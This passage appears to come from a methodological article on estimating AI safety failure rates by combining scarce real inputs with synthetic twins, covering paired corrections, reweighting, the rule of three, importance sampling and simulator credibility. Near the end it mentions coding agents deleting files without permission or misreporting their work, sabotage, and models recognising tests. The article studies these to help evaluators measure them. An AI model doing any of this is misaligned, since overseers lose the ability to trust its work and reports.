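In this formula, r̄ and s̄ are the failure rates on the real requests and their twins, and S is the rate on the large synthetic set. A weight of 0 leaves out the synthetic results, and a weight of 1 gives the earlier estimate. If the synthetic set is unlimited, the best weight is the covariance of the paired results divided by the variance of the twins' results. Here the best weight is 0.68, which gives an estimate of 13.4%.

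The best weight multiplies the variance of the estimate by 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between the paired results. *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (Chen, Guo and Li, 2026) gives the resulting planning rule: n pairs are as informative as n/(1 − ρ²) real inputs without twins.

| Correlation between paired results | Real inputs that 200 pairs are equal to |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | 220 |
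| 0.6 | 312 |
| 0.9 | 1,053 |

The correlation in the spying example is 0.6, so the synthetic set adds the equivalent of 112 real requests. This reduces the 95% margin of error from 4.6 points to 3.7, a useful but modest gain. Chen and colleagues show that, for pass-or-fail results, no other unbiased method can get more precision from the same predictions. On its own, the synthetic set was equivalent to only 64 real requests. It adds more when combined with the pairs because its constant error no longer matters.

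The weight matters most when the correlation is low. If the two versions have equal failure rates and a correlation of 0.3, using the full correction would make 200 pairs only as informative as 143 real inputs alone. *Adaptive Prediction-Powered AutoEval with Reliability and Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) likewise warns that correcting a poor automatic grader can take more real data than not using the grader.

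A very large synthetic set is rarely necessary. *Sim2Val* (Luo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a study of simulated driving and walking robots, gives a formula for the benefit of adding synthetic inputs. By this formula, 200 pairs with a correlation of 0.6 are equivalent to 244 real inputs if the evaluator adds 200 more synthetic inputs. Adding 2,000 instead raises the equivalent to 297, close to the limit of 312.

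Savings in practice have been smaller than the formula suggests. Badithela and colleagues saved just over 25% of their physical trials in an experiment where the correlation was 0.72, and just over 20% in one where it was 0.59. The formula would give 52% and 35%, but they used the unweighted estimate and cautious margins of error that hold even for small samples. In a third experiment the correlation was about zero and they saved nothing.

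The same method can correct a grader. In *Accelerating Unbiased LLM Evaluation via Synthetic Feedback*, Zhou, Song and Zanette (2025) combined human and language-model judgements of which of two replies was better. This reduced the number of human judgements needed by up to 12.2% with an existing model as the grader, and by up to 24.8% after they trained the grader on earlier human judgements. In a safety test, the method would pair human and automatic verdicts on the same replies.

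### What the correction assumes

The natural inputs must be a random sample of the use that the evaluator cares about, and the large synthetic set must represent the same use. Badithela and colleagues prove that their margins of error are valid for random draws, but they had about 120 real objects for the robot to pick up and took the extra simulated objects from a separate online collection. If those objects were easier for the simulated robot to pick up, the estimate would be too high, no matter how many of them it tried.

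The evaluator must also not use the pairs to build the test. A generator tuned on the 200 real requests will produce twins that match them unusually closely, so the difference measured on the pairs will understate the difference in the rest of the set.

The method also can't add much when the synthetic test rarely provokes the failure. If an assistant fails on 1% of real requests and 0.1% of their synthetic twins, the correlation can't exceed 0.31, even if every failure on a twin matches a real one. In that case, 200 pairs are equivalent to at most 222 real inputs.

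The correction is most useful when real inputs are scarce or expensive to run. A company that can replay a million of its own conversations has little need for it. An outside researcher with 200 donated conversations might benefit, but should first check whether collecting another 112 would be easier than building the twins.

### Reweighting before correcting

In the spying example, overt requests made up 90% of the original synthetic set but only 30% of real traffic, and the set gave a failure rate of 2.4%. The evaluator has to reweight this set to match the real mix, which gives 10.8%, and then add 3.5 points, the average difference between real requests and their twins, to reach 14.3%. Adding the 3.5 points without reweighting would give only 5.9%. The twins have the same mix as the real requests, so the difference between them corrects for style shift but not mix shift.

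The random sample of natural inputs also provides the weights. If 140 of 200 real requests are indirect, the estimated share is 70%, give or take 6 points. Since the assistant fails on 15% of synthetic indirect requests and 1% of overt ones, that uncertainty changes the result by less than a point. Having too few synthetic indirect requests can add more uncertainty. In a set of 1,000, only 100 would be indirect, and the uncertainty in their failure rate alone would give the reweighted result a margin of about 5 points. An advantage of synthetic data is that the generator can write more indirect requests to narrow this margin.

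Reweighting counts each synthetic input of kind k pₖ/qₖ times, so it can't account for a kind the synthetic set lacks, such as a language the generator never used. If that language makes up 5% of real requests, a random sample of 200 real requests will contain about ten in that language, enough to reveal the gap but too few to measure a failure rate. Until the evaluator has more, they should report that these requests could add anywhere from 0 to 5 percentage points to the overall failure rate. A kind that makes up 0.5% of requests would be absent from more than a third of such samples, in which case the evaluator would not know to look for it.

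### What a result of zero can rule out

If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n random inputs produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This chance drops to 5% when p is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. After 100,000 conversations without a failure, rates up to about 0.003% are still possible. At that rate, a service with a million conversations a day would have about 30 failures a day. Ruling out a rate of one in a million takes about three million conversations without a failure.

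The rule holds only if the grader catches every failure. If it misses half, the limit doubles to 6/n. Conversations from a few users provide less evidence than the same number from many different users.

Williams and colleagues used a stricter version of the rule of three when they looked for new kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's conversations. They assumed that their search would reliably notice a new kind only if it appeared at least ten times in the sample, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. With about 700,000 conversations, they could rule out only new kinds that occurred in more than roughly 0.0029% of conversations. The ordinary rule of three would have given a limit of 0.0004%.

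The paired correction can hide uncertainty about the real failure rate. If neither the real nor the synthetic version fails in any of 200 pairs, the correction is zero, and the usual formula gives it a margin of error of zero. But seeing no failures in 200 real requests is still consistent with a failure rate of up to 1.5%.

### Sampling likely failures more heavily

An evaluator looking for rare failures can sample the conversations most likely to contain them, then correct for that selection. Williams and colleagues suggest this for failures that even a large simulation would miss, such as one that occurs once in 10 million conversations.

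Suppose a classifier flags 1% of a company's conversations as risky, and a new model would fail in 1% of the flagged conversations and in one in 100,000 of the others. The overall failure rate would be about 0.011%, so an evaluator who sampled 10,000 conversations at random would expect about one failure. If the evaluator instead sampled 5,000 from each group, they would expect about 50, nearly all in the flagged group.

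The raw failure rate of 0.5% is now about 45 times too high. To correct it, the evaluator weights each result by how likely that input is in real use, p(x), relative to how likely it was in the sample, q(x):

R̂ = (1/n) Σ yᵢ p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. Flagged conversations make up 1% of real use and 50% of the sample, so each flagged failure counts as 0.02 of a failure. Fifty such failures give an estimated rate of 0.01%, close to the true rate.

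A failure in the unflagged group would count as 1.98, so a single one would triple the estimate. Even if there are none, the failure rate in that group could still be as high as 0.06% by the rule of three, which is several times the estimate. Sampling flagged conversations more heavily therefore gives a much more precise measure of the failures that the classifier catches, but it can't rule out failures that the classifier misses. The evaluator must give every kind of conversation some chance of being selected, and should draw more than 5,000 from the unflagged group if missed failures are the main worry.

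Synthetic tests can help evaluators decide which logged inputs to flag. Evaluators can use the synthetic prompts that provoke a failure to guide a search of the logs, then measure the failure rate on the natural inputs they find.

### Precedents in robotics and driving

Engineers have long had to decide how far to trust a simulator. In *Sim2Real Predictivity*, Kadian, Truong and colleagues (2019) scanned a laboratory room with three layouts of cardboard obstacles and rebuilt it in Habitat, a simulator used for a public robot-navigation contest. They ran nine navigation models through the same routes in the real room and the simulator, for a total of 810 runs. The physical half took about 40 hours.

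With settings like the contest's, the correlation between simulated and real success rates was only 0.18. Nearly every model succeeded almost every time in the simulator, but success rates with the real robot varied widely. One cause was that the simulated robot slid along walls it hit, and the models had learned to use this to take shortcuts. The real robot stopped on contact.

Kadian and colleagues switched off the sliding and tried different amounts of random error in the robot's movements. The best settings raised the correlation to 0.844 and included no movement error, although real robots never move exactly as instructed. The researchers therefore argue for judging a simulator by how well it predicts real results, not by how real it looks. The same standard applies to simulated customers and tools.

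The figure of 0.844 is probably optimistic because it comes from the best of 22 combinations of settings, chosen using the same nine models and the same room as the reported result. A fairer check would test the chosen settings on new models in another room.

Regulators of automated vehicles now require checks on simulators. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes regulations adopted in June 2026 that require manufacturers to show that their virtual test tools meet strict credibility criteria. Manufacturers must also test on tracks and real roads, then monitor and report how the vehicles perform in use. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, includes a part on assessing the credibility of virtual tools. A proposal listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*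 (2026) would make manufacturers document the scope and limits of each simulation tool.

Evaluators of chatbots could also combine credibility checks, real trials and monitoring after release. But they would have to repeat the checks more often because users' habits change, unlike the physics of braking, and a new model may exploit or recognise a simulation that the old one did not.

### What to report

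Tuncer and colleagues end their study of Turkish speech with a checklist for anyone who publishes results from synthetic recordings. Most of it carries over to safety tests, with some changes for rare failures and for models that recognise tests:

| Synthetic speech test | Synthetic safety test |
|---|---|
| Speech engine, voices and any cloning | Generator, instructions and filters; the grader and its error rate |
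| A small real sample from the same setting | Source, date, size and selection of the natural inputs; kinds missing from the synthetic set |
| Ranking agreement, with its uncertainty | The same, plus agreement among close competitors |
| Gap in error rate for each system | Gap, multiplicative error and number of failures for each system |
| Agreement on difficult sentences; false alarms | Paired results; false alarms as a share of synthetic failures |
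| Worth | Worth, plus the 3/n limit if no real input failed |
| – | How often the system labels twins and real inputs as tests |

Even listing what a test covers would be an improvement, because only 72 of the 210 safety benchmarks that Yu and colleagues reviewed explicitly specified the risks they covered.

Reporting how many recordings a synthetic set is worth also discourages false precision. Tuncer and colleagues point out that a set worth ten recordings can't support an error rate quoted to one decimal place. But they recommend using the same small real sample to choose the synthesiser and to report the worth of its output, which favours whichever synthesiser happened to suit that sample. An evaluator with 400 real inputs could use half to choose the generator and the other half to report how well it did. The minimum size of the real sample is an open question, although Tuncer and colleagues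 think comparisons like theirs need several hundred sentences.

### When there is no real sample

None of these methods works for an act such as helping to release a pathogen or disabling the controls on a dangerous system. Evaluators can't wait for real examples, so every rᵢ in the formula for the paired correction is missing. An absence of disasters so far also proves little if the model has never had a real opportunity to cause one.

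Evaluators can still check the simulation on related behaviour that does occur. A coding agent sometimes deletes files without permission or misreports its work, so a developer can compare how often it does these things in simulated and real sessions. The developer has little reason to trust the simulation on sabotage if these rates are very different. Similar rates mean the simulated tools and users are probably realistic enough for ordinary misconduct, but the model might still behave differently when the stakes are higher.

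An evaluator could also compare synthetic and real failure rates for minor and moderate harms to see how the gap changes as the harm becomes more serious. Extending that trend to catastrophic harm is a guess, because a model may refuse the worst requests for reasons that don't affect milder ones, and may recognise extreme scenarios as tests more often.

A test can replay a real incident, as the UK AI Security Institute's cybersecurity test did, but one incident can't show how often such incidents happen. A developer can also place a fake opportunity to misbehave, such as a password left in a file, inside otherwise real work. Only the opportunity is then synthetic, but the model may still detect that it is fake.

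A single simulated catastrophe would still be important evidence, but a result of zero is much harder to use. If a model commits no sabotage in 10,000 randomly generated scenarios, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 0.03% on its sabotage rate, but only for scenarios from the same generator.
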